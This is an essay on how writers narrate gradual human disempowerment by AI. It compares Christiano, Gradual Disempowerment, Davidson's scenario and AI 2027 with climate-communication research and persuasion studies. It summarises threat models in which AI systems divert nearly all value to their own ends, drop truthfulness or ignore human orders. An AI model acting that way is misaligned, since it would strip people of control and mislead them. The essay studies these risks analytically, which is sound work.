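*Manna* follows Jacob from his first headset to Australia, but researchers who describe a similar decline in non-fiction rarely give readers a character to follow. Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* share several habits of style that make them apply to more situations but also make them harder to picture.

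### Institutions, "eventually" and missing actors

Christiano begins with two people, the voter Bob and the candidate Alice. Once the decline starts, they disappear, and he writes about corporations, investors, law enforcement and legislation. "Law enforcement" covers a village constable as well as a national police force, so the argument doesn't depend on any particular country. But readers never learn what happens when somebody in this world calls the police. The closest he comes to a scene is the ignored military order, which he describes in two sentences.

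Christiano uses the word "eventually" instead of dates. It opens six sentences in Part I of the essay, including one in each of the four declines he lists. He writes of corporations serving their customers: "Eventually this mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." The word lets him describe a direction without predicting how long anything will take, so no missed deadline can prove him wrong. But it also omits the steps between a company serving its customers and robbing them, so a reader who doubts that regulators would allow this has no specific step to dispute.

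In each of the four declines, an institution does roughly what people want by some measure, and then, after the word "eventually", it deceives them. The repetition suggests a general process, and a reader could easily add a fifth entry for hospitals or schools. But the entries could appear in any order, because nothing that happens to the investors affects the police. Kulveit and colleagues do connect the economy, culture and the state, but only after discussing each one separately.

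Many of the sentences also leave out who is acting. Christiano writes that "human control over levers of power gradually becomes less and less effective". Kulveit and colleagues write that human decision-making "might come to be seen as an inefficiency or security risk", without saying who would see it that way. A version with people in it might read, "In 2034 the mayor orders the water company to cut its prices, and the company's AI files appeals until she leaves office."

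Leaving out the actors suits the argument, since both accounts describe outcomes that nobody chose. But it also hides the people who could have refused. Before a ministry treats human judgement as a security risk, one official has to propose the policy and another has to approve it. Anyone who expects people to resist would want to know why neither official did.

Some writers make up for the lack of characters with an image. BlueDot's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary* makes the reader a character with the words "You find yourself in 2040". Money is plentiful and the AI companions are charming, but you have no job and no power to change anything. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud compared the last human owners to a "useless head of state" in a machine economy they don't understand. These images are easy to remember, but they describe life after the decline is over. Duvenaud's image also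 concerns a part of the argument he finds unclear, since he called the question of whether those owners would keep their property "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story".

### The request for one detailed trajectory

Readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* noticed that it lacks a story. In a 2025 online discussion, one described its illustrations as "small, local examples that embody one of the abstract arguments", which fairly describes the cup of coffee, the students who avoid radiology and the Sydney chatbot. The reader wanted a longer, "partly arbitrary" picture of how the arguments might play out together. For example, if somebody objected that the state would deal with the problem, the writer would work out what the state might look like in five years.

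The same reader pointed out that researchers worried about misaligned AI had already faced the same problem. When people rejected their abstract arguments, the researchers wrote out examples of how things could go wrong. The reader accepted some parts of those examples and not others, and was unsure how convincing a similar account of disempowerment would be.

One commenter asked for a simple story in which no person ends up with the power, to serve as an "existence proof". Another writer's concrete story had already persuaded them that a different kind of AI catastrophe was at least vaguely plausible.

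The usual reply is that any detailed story will almost certainly be wrong. Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Another participant in the 2025 discussion, who had written a concrete story, put the probability of anything even roughly like it at 0.1 per cent. A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added. If it has 20 steps, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole story is about 1.2 per cent likely (0.8 to the power of 20).

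But even if each story is unlikely, the chance that one of them comes true can be much higher. If 30 stories each have a 1 per cent chance and no two can both come true, the chance that one of them does is 30 per cent. A story offered as an existence proof is meant for someone who cannot see how the outcome could happen. It can succeed even if the whole group is unlikely, as long as none of its steps is absurd, but it does not show how much to worry.

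*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* numbers several paths instead of relying on a single story, so readers can accept one without accepting the others. One reader picked out path 4.2, in which organisations that keep a human veto cannot compete, as "looking a bit too probable". Such a list is harder to refute than one long story, but it gives readers less of a narrative to follow.

### Questions, numbers and people

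Davidson tried to write the missing story himself, although he doubts the thesis. In his scenario, about 20 companies develop the leading AI systems, several parts of the world have their own, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt them for customers. The systems do not seek power but are not fully aligned, and people who use them anyway get ahead.

These people then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. They ask who they are to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips, and say they do not care what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that plays down the danger and treat warnings from the remaining truth-seekers as attacks on their status. Developers gradually stop offering AI that is truthful on certain topics because it makes them look bad. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that provide a little value and divert more than 99 per cent to their own purposes.

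An imaginary sceptic interrupts Davidson's account with questions, such as why the elites don't get together and stop this. Davidson answers that there are hundreds of them, that their own lives are not in danger, and that they cannot check one another's promises. To check them, one country's AI would have to inspect all the data and code behind another's, and the second country refuses because the inspector might pass on its secrets. The account lacks characters and dates, but the questions keep the reader going because each answer has to deal with an obvious objection. Davidson still thought cultural change on this scale was unlikely, because cultures often change when older generations die, and he did not expect that to happen in this future.

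The first version has no turning point. In a second version, Davidson assumes that developers have solved alignment. He suggests that people might vote on what to do with the stars, and that the few who still want the truth would lose. That vote would be something like a turning point because it would have a date and a result, even if public opinion had settled the matter years earlier.

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is far longer and, in its author's words, "deliberately extremely specific". In it, office workers by the late 2020s hold a morning meeting, check on their AI systems and approve whatever the law says a person must approve, all in a few hours. Firms that lay off many people sometimes find that one of them knew something essential, but can't tell which one, so most firms keep their staff and stop hiring. A 2033 American law reserves household robot services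 for small local businesses. A man in Prescott, Arizona, can then borrow money for ten plumbing robots and call himself a business owner while AI does the planning and the accounts.

That man appears for only a few sentences, and the numbers do more to hold the reader's attention. Robots do the work of about 1 billion people in 2035, 15 billion in 2037, 90 billion in 2038 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. In 2037 America and China launch weapons at each other's factories on Mars, and AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system before the weapons arrive. People had already left the negotiating to AI by then, so even this dramatic event is not the point where they lose control.

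*A History of the Future* lacks detail where its argument most needs it. In the last part, headed "2040+", the word "eventually" reappears, and a parable replaces the laws and elections. It begins: "A thousand people go to a thousand AIs and say: do like so." The AI systems obey, but competition favours whatever spreads fastest, and most people end up "standing powerless as they watch the heavens get eaten by machines". One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully helpful. Davidson raises much the same objection, which the story's fifteen years of invented history do not resolve.

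The detail gave readers specific claims to test and ideas to borrow, which a sentence about levers of power would not have done. One reader tested the prediction that robot factories would cover Mars by 2055. Starting from one square mile, they would need about 26 doublings to cover the planet's 55 million square miles. The reader thought a doubling every year was reasonable with technology slightly better than today's, but expected much better technology and therefore a much earlier date. Another reader liked an episode in which the Chinese Communist Party guarantees the future existence of at least a billion Han Chinese people, and suggested a constitutional guarantee for Americans too, since it would be easier to ask for one now than later.

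Unlike the other accounts, *Europe 2031* (2026) has a main character. It also gives dates for a gradual decline, but the decline is Europe's loss of influence, mostly to America and China, rather than humanity's loss of influence to AI. Florence Dubois is a 28-year-old official at the European Commission when the story opens in January 2025. She and her friend Christian Voss, who runs a start-up in San Francisco, are invented, but the events up to mid-2026 are otherwise real. Dubois then writes a memo asking what Europe will do if its own AI companies cannot catch up. Her director calls it thoughtful and promises to pass it on. In 2028, when Washington forces the Dutch to stop selling chip-making machines to China, she remembers his friendly face.

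The introduction calls policymakers' choices "often reasonable" when "taken one by one", as a slow-erosion story would, but the plot has two turning points. In September 2026 the French and German leaders give a cautious speech instead of the bold one their technical advisers wanted, and the story divides into two branches, "The Drift" and "The Fight". In March 2031, on the first branch, European leaders meet in Washington to choose between America, China and neither. Two American officials wear earpieces connected to an AI that knows the visitors' illnesses and love affairs. By then Dubois has already told colleagues that the time for meaningful action ended somewhere between 2025 and 2027, at least three years before this meeting, which is the story's most exciting chapter.

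Branching stories almost inevitably have a turning point, because the writer has to choose a moment when events could go either way. *AI 2027* splits at a committee vote, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives each of its five scenarios two endings. The format suits writers who want to advise governments, since it shows readers what to do differently. A story about slow erosion could instead compare two habits, for example by following one hospital that practises working without AI and another that doesn't.

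Some writers explicitly ask for a sudden change. In *White Collar 2031* (2026), Dahlgren had an AI describe how various professions decline, and told it that people should lose their work "gradually then suddenly" and that each account should end ambiguously. Dahlgren also asked for a dystopia, explaining "I want a good read", and warned that the result was not the most likely future.

### Devices for telling the story

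A narrator who looks back can point out what people missed at the time. In 2034 an AI interviewer asks Dubois when she understood what was happening. She says she understood a year before most of her colleagues and "about three years too late". But hindsight can make the past too neat, because a narrator who names the fatal year creates a turning point. Two narrators who disagree about the year would suit a slow-erosion story better.

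When a story follows one household or office over several years, small changes add up because readers remember how things used to be. But one office can lose influence while the rest of the country keeps it, so the writer also has to suggest that other offices are losing influence too.

A repeated scene makes gradual change easier to see because everything else stays the same. The row of captains' portraits in *WALL-E* does this in a few seconds, and the text messages that close most chapters of *Europe 2031* work similarly. Voss answers Brussels' optimism with "lol" in January 2025, and in August 2030 he writes that he is sorry and means it.

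A chart can show readers something that none of the characters know. The website of *AI 2027* has a dashboard whose figures change as the reader scrolls. The writer of a slow-erosion story could plot a society's ability to reverse course against the ability it would need, and mark the point where the first falls below the second beside a chapter in which little happens. The mark would look more exact than anyone's knowledge of the real threshold, so the writer would have to say that the numbers were invented.

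The following illustration combines a single office with a repeated scene:

In April 2027, Helen Marsh, a council housing officer, reads the software's ranking of 30 families for an empty flat. She moves a woman with a sick child from fourth place to first and types one line to explain why.

In April 2030, the software ranks 400 families for eleven flats, and Helen has until noon to object. She wants to move one family up, but she has to choose a reason from a menu that doesn't include hers.

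In April 2034, Helen receives a list of the families who have new flats, with a button marked "Confirm". By the time she presses it after lunch, the first families have already collected their keys.

Helen loses her say without any quarrel or disaster, and the families may be better housed than if she had chosen. Davidson could read the scene as a sensible handover. The scene also doesn't show that the loss is permanent, since the council might give Helen her old powers back the following week. Showing permanence would take a fourth version, in which the software fails, the council asks Helen to allocate the flats herself, and she finds that nobody has kept a list of who is waiting.

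## What slow climate harm teaches about telling such stories

Writers on pollution and climate change have been describing harm without a climax for decades. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon studies how they do it. He defines slow violence as destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, over long periods and large areas, "an attritional violence that is typically not viewed as violence at all".

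### Harm that stars nobody

One of Nixon's examples is Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed during the Vietnam War. More than thirty years after the last spraying flight, its poisons were still building up in ducks and fish and in the people who ate them. In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial said the United States had killed or helped kill at least 1.5 million people "during our dozen years there". Nixon objects that this phrase leaves out everyone who died from the war's effects after it ended.

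Nixon gives several reasons why slow harm rarely holds people's attention. Victims fall ill long after the cause, when few people remember it. Scientists disagree about what made them ill, and companies with money at stake encourage the disagreement. A politician who pays for prevention will probably leave office before it shows results, so politicians usually answer "yes, but not now, not yet". Slow disasters also "star nobody" and, unlike a burning tower, need explaining.

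Most of the writers Nixon admires were also campaigners. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) made the pesticide DDT notorious by tracing what she called "death by indirection". Nixon also discusses Ken Saro-Wiwa, who campaigned against Shell's pollution of the Niger Delta until Nigeria's military government executed him in 1995. Ten years later, people in the west of Ireland who opposed a Shell refinery near their homes painted a huge mural of him. Saro-Wiwa had become the face, recognisable even to strangers, of a scattered and technical grievance. Arundhati Roy used her fame as a novelist to draw attention to Indian villagers whose land a dam would flood.

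Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007) comes closest to solving the problem of plot. It reworks the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide factory and killed between 4,000 and 15,000 people almost at once. Sinha sets the novel twenty years later and gives the leak only a small part, and as Nixon reads it, the aftermath gradually becomes the event. The case has passed through thirteen judges, the company's American bosses have never appeared in court, and people are still ill.

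Nixon finds another strong image in the Niger Delta, in villages that had no electricity while Shell burned off gas overhead all night. He describes them as "Too dark for education, too bright for sleep". The description is true, and it lets readers grasp a whole economic arrangement at once.

A story about AI could use Sinha's order of events. It could begin years after a famous incident, when reporters have gone home, and follow the emergency powers that officials gave an AI system during the week of the incident and never took back. It would be harder to show the harm through people's bodies, as Sinha does, because people who have lost their influence may be in excellent health, unlike Bhopal's survivors with their damaged lungs.

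Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) reports the geographer Thom Davies's objection that the people who suffer slow violence usually do notice it, and that it is out of sight only for everyone else. Nixon partly anticipates this when he asks whose testimony counts. In a slow-erosion story, some people would probably also notice early, such as tenants who can no longer find anyone to appeal to. A writer might do better to ask why nobody acted on their complaints than to describe a loss that nobody could see.

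### What fits between two editions

Nixon built his idea partly on the work of Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who wrote about "structural violence", the harm that unequal institutions cause without anyone using physical force. Galtung also tried to explain what newspapers leave out. *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) compares an editor to someone tuning a radio that picks up only signals within its range, and lists twelve features that help an event become news. The first is "frequency", the time an event takes to unfold and make sense. A murder can happen between two issues of a daily paper, but a dam takes much longer to build, so the paper reports only the opening ceremony.

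Several of the other features also work against slow change. Editors prefer events with one clear meaning and a named person who caused them. Galtung and Ruge suggest that the preference for a named person follows partly from frequency, since a person can act within a day, while social structures take longer to have effects. A person is also easier to photograph. Bad news has an advantage because destruction is usually quick. An accident can kill in a moment someone who took twenty years to bring up. A gradual loss of human influence would be bad news, but it would lack this advantage because it would happen slowly.

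But the evidence for frequency is weak. Galtung and Ruge examined 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They tested whether an event that lacks one feature needs more of another, and found, for example, that ordinary people mostly appeared in a worse light than leaders. They did not test frequency, and could hardly have done so with three crises and no slow trends. *International News: Methods, Data and Theory*, a later critique in the same journal, adds that the whole theory may be impossible to disprove.

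Newspapers report some trends, usually when somebody publishes a figure. For example, American employees' shrinking share of national income made headlines when it fell below half. Nothing in the economy changes at 50 per cent, but crossing a round number gave newspapers an event to report, as the opening ceremony does for a dam.

### Forgetting what was normal

Even people who pay attention may compare the present with the wrong past. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures losses from there.

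Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 1 per cent a year and a scientist's career lasts thirty years. Over three successive careers the stock falls by 60 per cent, but each scientist sees it fall by only about a quarter from its level when they started.

Baselines can shift much faster than that. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to find posts about the weather and checked 6,000 posts by hand. For every county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the average for that week in 1981–1990. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could test whether people who had already lived through unusual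 temperatures still posted about them.

People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in cold weeks or unusually hot in hot, humid ones. But the effect faded after about five years of similar temperatures. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

People may have stopped remarking on extreme temperatures because they had adapted, for instance by buying better coats or air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on them, and the effect had not shrunk.

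A town that warms by 0.05 degrees a year is four degrees hotter after eighty years, but never more than a quarter of a degree hotter than it was five years earlier. In simulations of a high-emissions century, Moore and colleagues found that about a quarter of years would feel cooler than people had come to expect. They studied only average temperatures, and thought people might not get used to floods or fires so quickly. They also used social media posts to measure attention, which is imperfect because people can worry about something they have stopped mentioning.

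If people judge their influence in the same way, an official in 2034 would compare her powers with those she had in about 2029, so the difference might never seem large. Nobody has tested this. Losing a power may also be more like a flood than a warm week, since people tend to remember the day they were overruled.

### What frogs do

Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that sits still in slowly heated water until it dies. They call the story apocryphal. Kasirzadeh uses it too.

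Real frogs try to leave as the water becomes uncomfortable. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs gradually and found that healthy ones struggled to escape and only those whose brains he had removed stayed.

The mistake matters because the familiar version suggests that the victim feels nothing. Moore and colleagues found that people still felt worse in extreme temperatures even after they stopped talking about them. A frog can also save itself with one jump, but a company with automated rivals may have no such escape, and a citizen cannot leave the economy at all. Goltz's brainless frogs are a better comparison for enfeeblement, in which people stay put because they have lost the ability to judge their situation.

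### Two charts of the same winters

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, looked for a way to make gradual warming more noticeable without exaggerating it. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a chart of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a chart showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired charts with equally strong trends, then asked people to rate the effect of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

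| Experiment | People analysed | Temperature chart | Lake chart | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town | 766 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| Five real lakes | 235 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 0.49 |

The effect size (Cohen's *d*) is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Values of 0.4 to 0.5 are moderate. People who saw the lake chart even judged the temperature change to be larger than people who saw the temperature chart did. The result held up in repeat experiments, including one that added a trend line to the temperature chart. But the researchers chose the five lakes with the strongest trends for the test with real lakes, so a typical lake might have a smaller effect.

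Liu and colleagues think the lake chart works partly by creating the illusion of a sudden change. In a third experiment, 73 per cent of people who saw it said there was a point at which the pattern changed sharply, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the temperature chart. Neither chart had such a point, because the researchers had made the underlying trend perfectly steady. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

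A slightly warmer decade looks like ordinary variation because temperatures differ so much from year to year. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so when mostly frozen winters give way to mostly unfrozen ones, the change looks sudden. A statistical model used to date a sudden change also gave more certain estimates for the lake data than for the temperature data. But the model assumed that a sudden change had occurred, so it better explains where people see a break than why they see one. Emotion may contribute too, since a lost skating season means more to most people than a degree or two of warming.

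"We are not hoodwinking people," co-author Rachit Dubey told Grist, an environmental news site. The data are accurate, but many readers come away believing in a jump that never happened. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of chart together where possible. That seems the honest solution, although it might weaken the effect. They measured people's impressions after a two-minute task and did not test whether those impressions lasted.

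### A truthful yes or no about influence

The lake chart relies on a real distinction, because whether ice forms doesn't depend on what the researchers would like. A yes-or-no measure of human influence would need a dividing line with a similar basis in fact.

Imagine a town whose water company uses AI to run its pumps. Once a year, in a drill, engineers switch the AI off and time how long they need to get the water flowing by hand. The time grows by four hours every year:

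| Year | Hours needed | Under 12 hours? | Under 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 14 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 18 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 22 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 26 | No | No |
| 6 | 30 | No | No |

The engineers seem to lose control in year 2 with a 12-hour limit, and in year 5 with a 24-hour limit. If the town's water tower holds exactly one day's supply, the 12-hour limit is arbitrary but the 24-hour limit is not, because the taps run dry after 24 hours.

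This shows whether the town can do without AI for one purpose, but not whether its people can still decide what the water company does. It would be more relevant to ask, for example, whether elected councillors overturned any of the housing software's choices this year, and whether the families they preferred moved in. If they overturned none, that might only mean that they agreed with the software. Records of lake ice don't have this problem, because freezing doesn't depend on what anyone wants, whereas people's influence can be tested only when they want something. The record should therefore cover only serious attempts to change a decision, and somebody should fix the question before knowing which version makes the most alarming chart.

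Adding up many such answers brings back the original difficulty of having no clear turning point. If 200 councils kept this record, the number that could still overturn a decision might fall from 190 to 60 over ten years without a sharp drop in any one year, and the national chart would be as gradual as the temperature chart. A story about a council that lost this ability could still show the actual year its answer changed.

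### The dispute over tipping points

Climate scientists have already tried describing slow change in terms of a dramatic threshold. The phrase "tipping point" came from studies of racial segregation in American neighbourhoods, and Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) popularised it. Climate researchers such as James Hansen adopted it a few years later, partly to convey urgency. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now uses it for a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The *Global Tipping Points Report* (2023) had more than 200 contributors.

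In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, published online in December 2024, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue that the term "tipping point" covers too many different things. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying, but far too slow to count as abrupt. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, yet reviews of tipping points often include it.

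Some parts of the climate may have no fixed temperature threshold for collapse. One review put the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents between 1.4 and 8 degrees of warming. In some climate models, the currents collapse in one run and survive in another with identical emissions, so no particular temperature marks the boundary. If human institutions behave like that, two countries could hand over the same decisions to AI at the same speed, and only one might lose the ability to reverse course, perhaps because of a close election.

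Kopp and colleagues also worry about the effects of mistaking a target for a threshold. Governments negotiated the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, but many participants in the 2017 climate talks confused such targets with tipping points. People who believe catastrophe begins at 1.5 degrees may give up once the world passes it, or they may see that life goes on and stop trusting scientists. *Tipping into Confusion*, a short comment on the critique, describes the danger as an "illusion of scientific precision".

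The critics have a stronger case about how tipping points are defined than about how the public reacts to them. They present their claims about fatalism and lost trust as hypotheses for others to test. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points were no more or less likely to think climate change was controllable than people who read about steady warming. Kopp and colleagues do not deny that parts of the climate could change irreversibly. They want scientists to say separately whether a change is abrupt, whether it is irreversible and whether it reinforces itself.

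That advice suits slow-erosion stories well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loss that may be irreversible but need not be abrupt, so a melting ice sheet is a closer comparison than a tipping point. The advice is also a reason to be cautious about stories that name a fatal date, as *AI 2027* does with December 2027. If a researcher seriously announced that people would lose control for good in 2030, an ordinary 2031 would not show whether the prediction was right, because in these accounts life goes on as usual after the point of no return. Sceptics would call it a false alarm, and believers might give up.

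Liu and colleagues end their paper by recommending that people "define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions". This is compatible with what Kopp and colleagues want, though it sounds like the opposite, if everyone knows that people chose the threshold. Kopp and colleagues accept the Paris temperature goals as useful milestones on that condition. Similarly, a parliament could ban AI from making final decisions about prison sentences without claiming that the first automated sentence would end self-government.

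### Where the comparison with climate fails

Climate scientists agree on how to measure temperature, and the main cause of the warming is well established. But there is no agreed unit for the human influence that erodes in these AI stories. Moore and colleagues could detect a shifting baseline only because there were weather records from the 1980s. Nobody kept a similar record of how many decisions people made in those years, or how many they could have reversed.

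More warming is also worse for most people, so Kopp and colleagues can say that every fraction of a degree matters. The same isn't true of every decision people hand to a machine, since some of those decisions turn out better. A decline in human decision-making could mean that a society is losing control, or just that it has automated routine work such as payroll.

The victims are harder to identify too. The writers Nixon discusses could meet people with cancer or flooded fields and ask readers to care about them. Someone who lives comfortably and votes in elections that change nothing has lost something important, but many readers would gladly trade places with them, and "violence" seems the wrong word for the loss.

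Measurements of human influence may be less trustworthy than measurements of temperature. Warming does not change what a thermometer measures, but AI can write the news, summarise the statistics and advise the officials who decide what to count. Anyone who wants to know in 2040 how much influence people have lost will need records that people began keeping well before then and can still check without AI.

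## Whether plausible stories move people to act

Someone can believe that AI will gradually take over most decisions, worry about it, and still do nothing. Belief here means how likely a person thinks an outcome is, and concern means how much it matters to that person compared with other problems. Action means doing something about it, such as signing a petition, giving money or changing a vote. Support for a policy lies between concern and action, because a person can agree with a law in a survey without doing anything further. The lake chart that Liu and colleagues tested changed people's beliefs about the damage, which does not necessarily lead to concern or action.

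Slow-erosion stories may be easier to believe than takeover stories but harder to act on. They extend familiar trends, such as the use of software to screen job applicants or choose what people watch, but they have no deadline, culprit or single remedy. Takeover stories require people to believe in machines with secret plans, but they have a villain and often a date, and they suggest an obvious demand, which is to stop building such machines.

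Even if the hypothesis is right, either kind of story could move more people to act. Suppose 1,000 people hear each one. If 200 believe the takeover story and 10 per cent of them act, it leads 20 people to act. If 500 believe the slow-erosion story, it also leads 20 people to act if 4 per cent of them do.

### How detail affects belief

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail can make a story seem more likely. They described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second answer. That answer cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the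 conjunction fallacy.

Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, but that cannot explain the results of another of their experiments, with 115 professional forecasters in 1982. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14 per cent for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group gave an average of 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the whole sequence felt more likely.

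A slow-erosion story can have the same effect. Suppose it has five steps: firms automate most jobs, taxes come mainly from AI profits, officials pay less attention to voters, people lose the skills to manage without AI, and nobody can reverse the process. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance of happening (0.8 to the power of 5). A listener who finds every step plausible could easily conclude that the whole story will probably happen.

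The conjunction fallacy makes any detailed story seem more likely, including *AI 2027*, which has far more detail than most accounts of slow erosion. Christiano's *What failure looks like* has fewer specifics, which makes it more likely to be true but may make it seem less likely. Familiar trends are therefore only one reason a story seems plausible, and a well-told takeover story may seem plausible for other reasons.

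Being absorbed in a story also affects belief. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption "narrative transportation" in 2000. In their best-known experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and found fewer false notes in the text. Calling the story fiction made little difference. Part of the link could run the other way, since people may be more easily absorbed in a story they already agree with.

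Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, mostly support the idea. Van Laer and colleagues (2014) drew on 76 articles and linked absorption to realistic stories, plots that readers can picture and characters they can identify with. Slow-erosion stories in research writing are often realistic but lack such characters. Braddock and Dillard (2016) found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with both beliefs and intentions, and 0.23 with behaviour. These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation between people. The figure for behaviour is based on only five studies.

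### Deadlines, culprits and remedies

People tend to picture near events in concrete detail and distant ones in abstract terms, according to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. A near deadline should therefore make a danger feel more pressing. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this for AI in an experiment with 2,440 American adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They gave each of three groups a different date for job losses from "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060) and gave a control group no forecast.

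Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Forecasts with nearer dates generally had no more effect than those with distant ones. A university news article, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), mentions slightly more worry among people who saw shorter timelines, but again no significant change in their views on government safety nets. The lack of a deadline may therefore matter less than hypothesized, although some people may not have believed the date of 2026.

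The evidence on culprits is less direct. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein (2005) let players in an economic game pay to punish someone who had been selfish. Players punished more harshly when they knew the person's number, even though they could learn nothing about the person from it. Naming a chief executive in a slow-erosion story would probably make readers angrier, but it would misrepresent the story's argument, in which a competitor would have done much the same.

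A story's effect also depends on whether it offers a remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles on messages that try to frighten people into doing something. The messages had a modest effect on average. The effect was larger when they assured people that the recommended action would work, and when people had to take the action only once, such as getting a vaccination, rather than repeatedly. Slow-erosion stories have trouble meeting either condition, because keeping human skills alive takes effort every year and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. A story could still end with a specific request, such as a law that makes hospitals practise working without AI.

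### The word "gradual"

The name "gradual disempowerment" may make the risk seem less urgent. One reader in a forum discussion of the paper liked the argument but bet that the phrase would suggest "many decades or longer" to most people. The reader thought the process could take anywhere from a few months to several years.

A gradual change can be quick, but in everyday speech "gradual" suggests slowness, so the reader's worry is reasonable. The blunter title of the paper's conference version makes the stakes clearer but is just as vague about the time span.

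A writer could say "step by step" instead, or give a range of years in the opening sentence. A cheap survey of a few hundred people could test how long each phrase suggests, though nobody seems to have published one. Correcting the time span would make the story more accurate, but Menon and Zhang's results give little reason to expect that it would also increase support for new policies.

At least one reader did see the urgency. A fairly senior employee at a large technology company had sent another person in the same discussion a link to the paper, with a message saying, in effect, that everyone was doomed.

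### Experiments on AI messages

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

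The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, but people in every group still saw immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. If this holds for other pairs of messages, campaigners could tell both a takeover story and a slow-erosion story without one weakening the other.

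A takeover story can also convince a willing audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The attendees had chosen to come, Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and there was no comparison group. The survey also did not cover what anyone did afterwards.

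Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did record action. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions. The table gives the changes compared with people who read no statement, in percentage points:

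| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Participants could then sign a real petition on Change.org. Almost 43 per cent said they intended to, but only about 3 per cent did. About half of the signatures went to the balanced petition, which called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything, even though the balanced one had increased demand for intervention.

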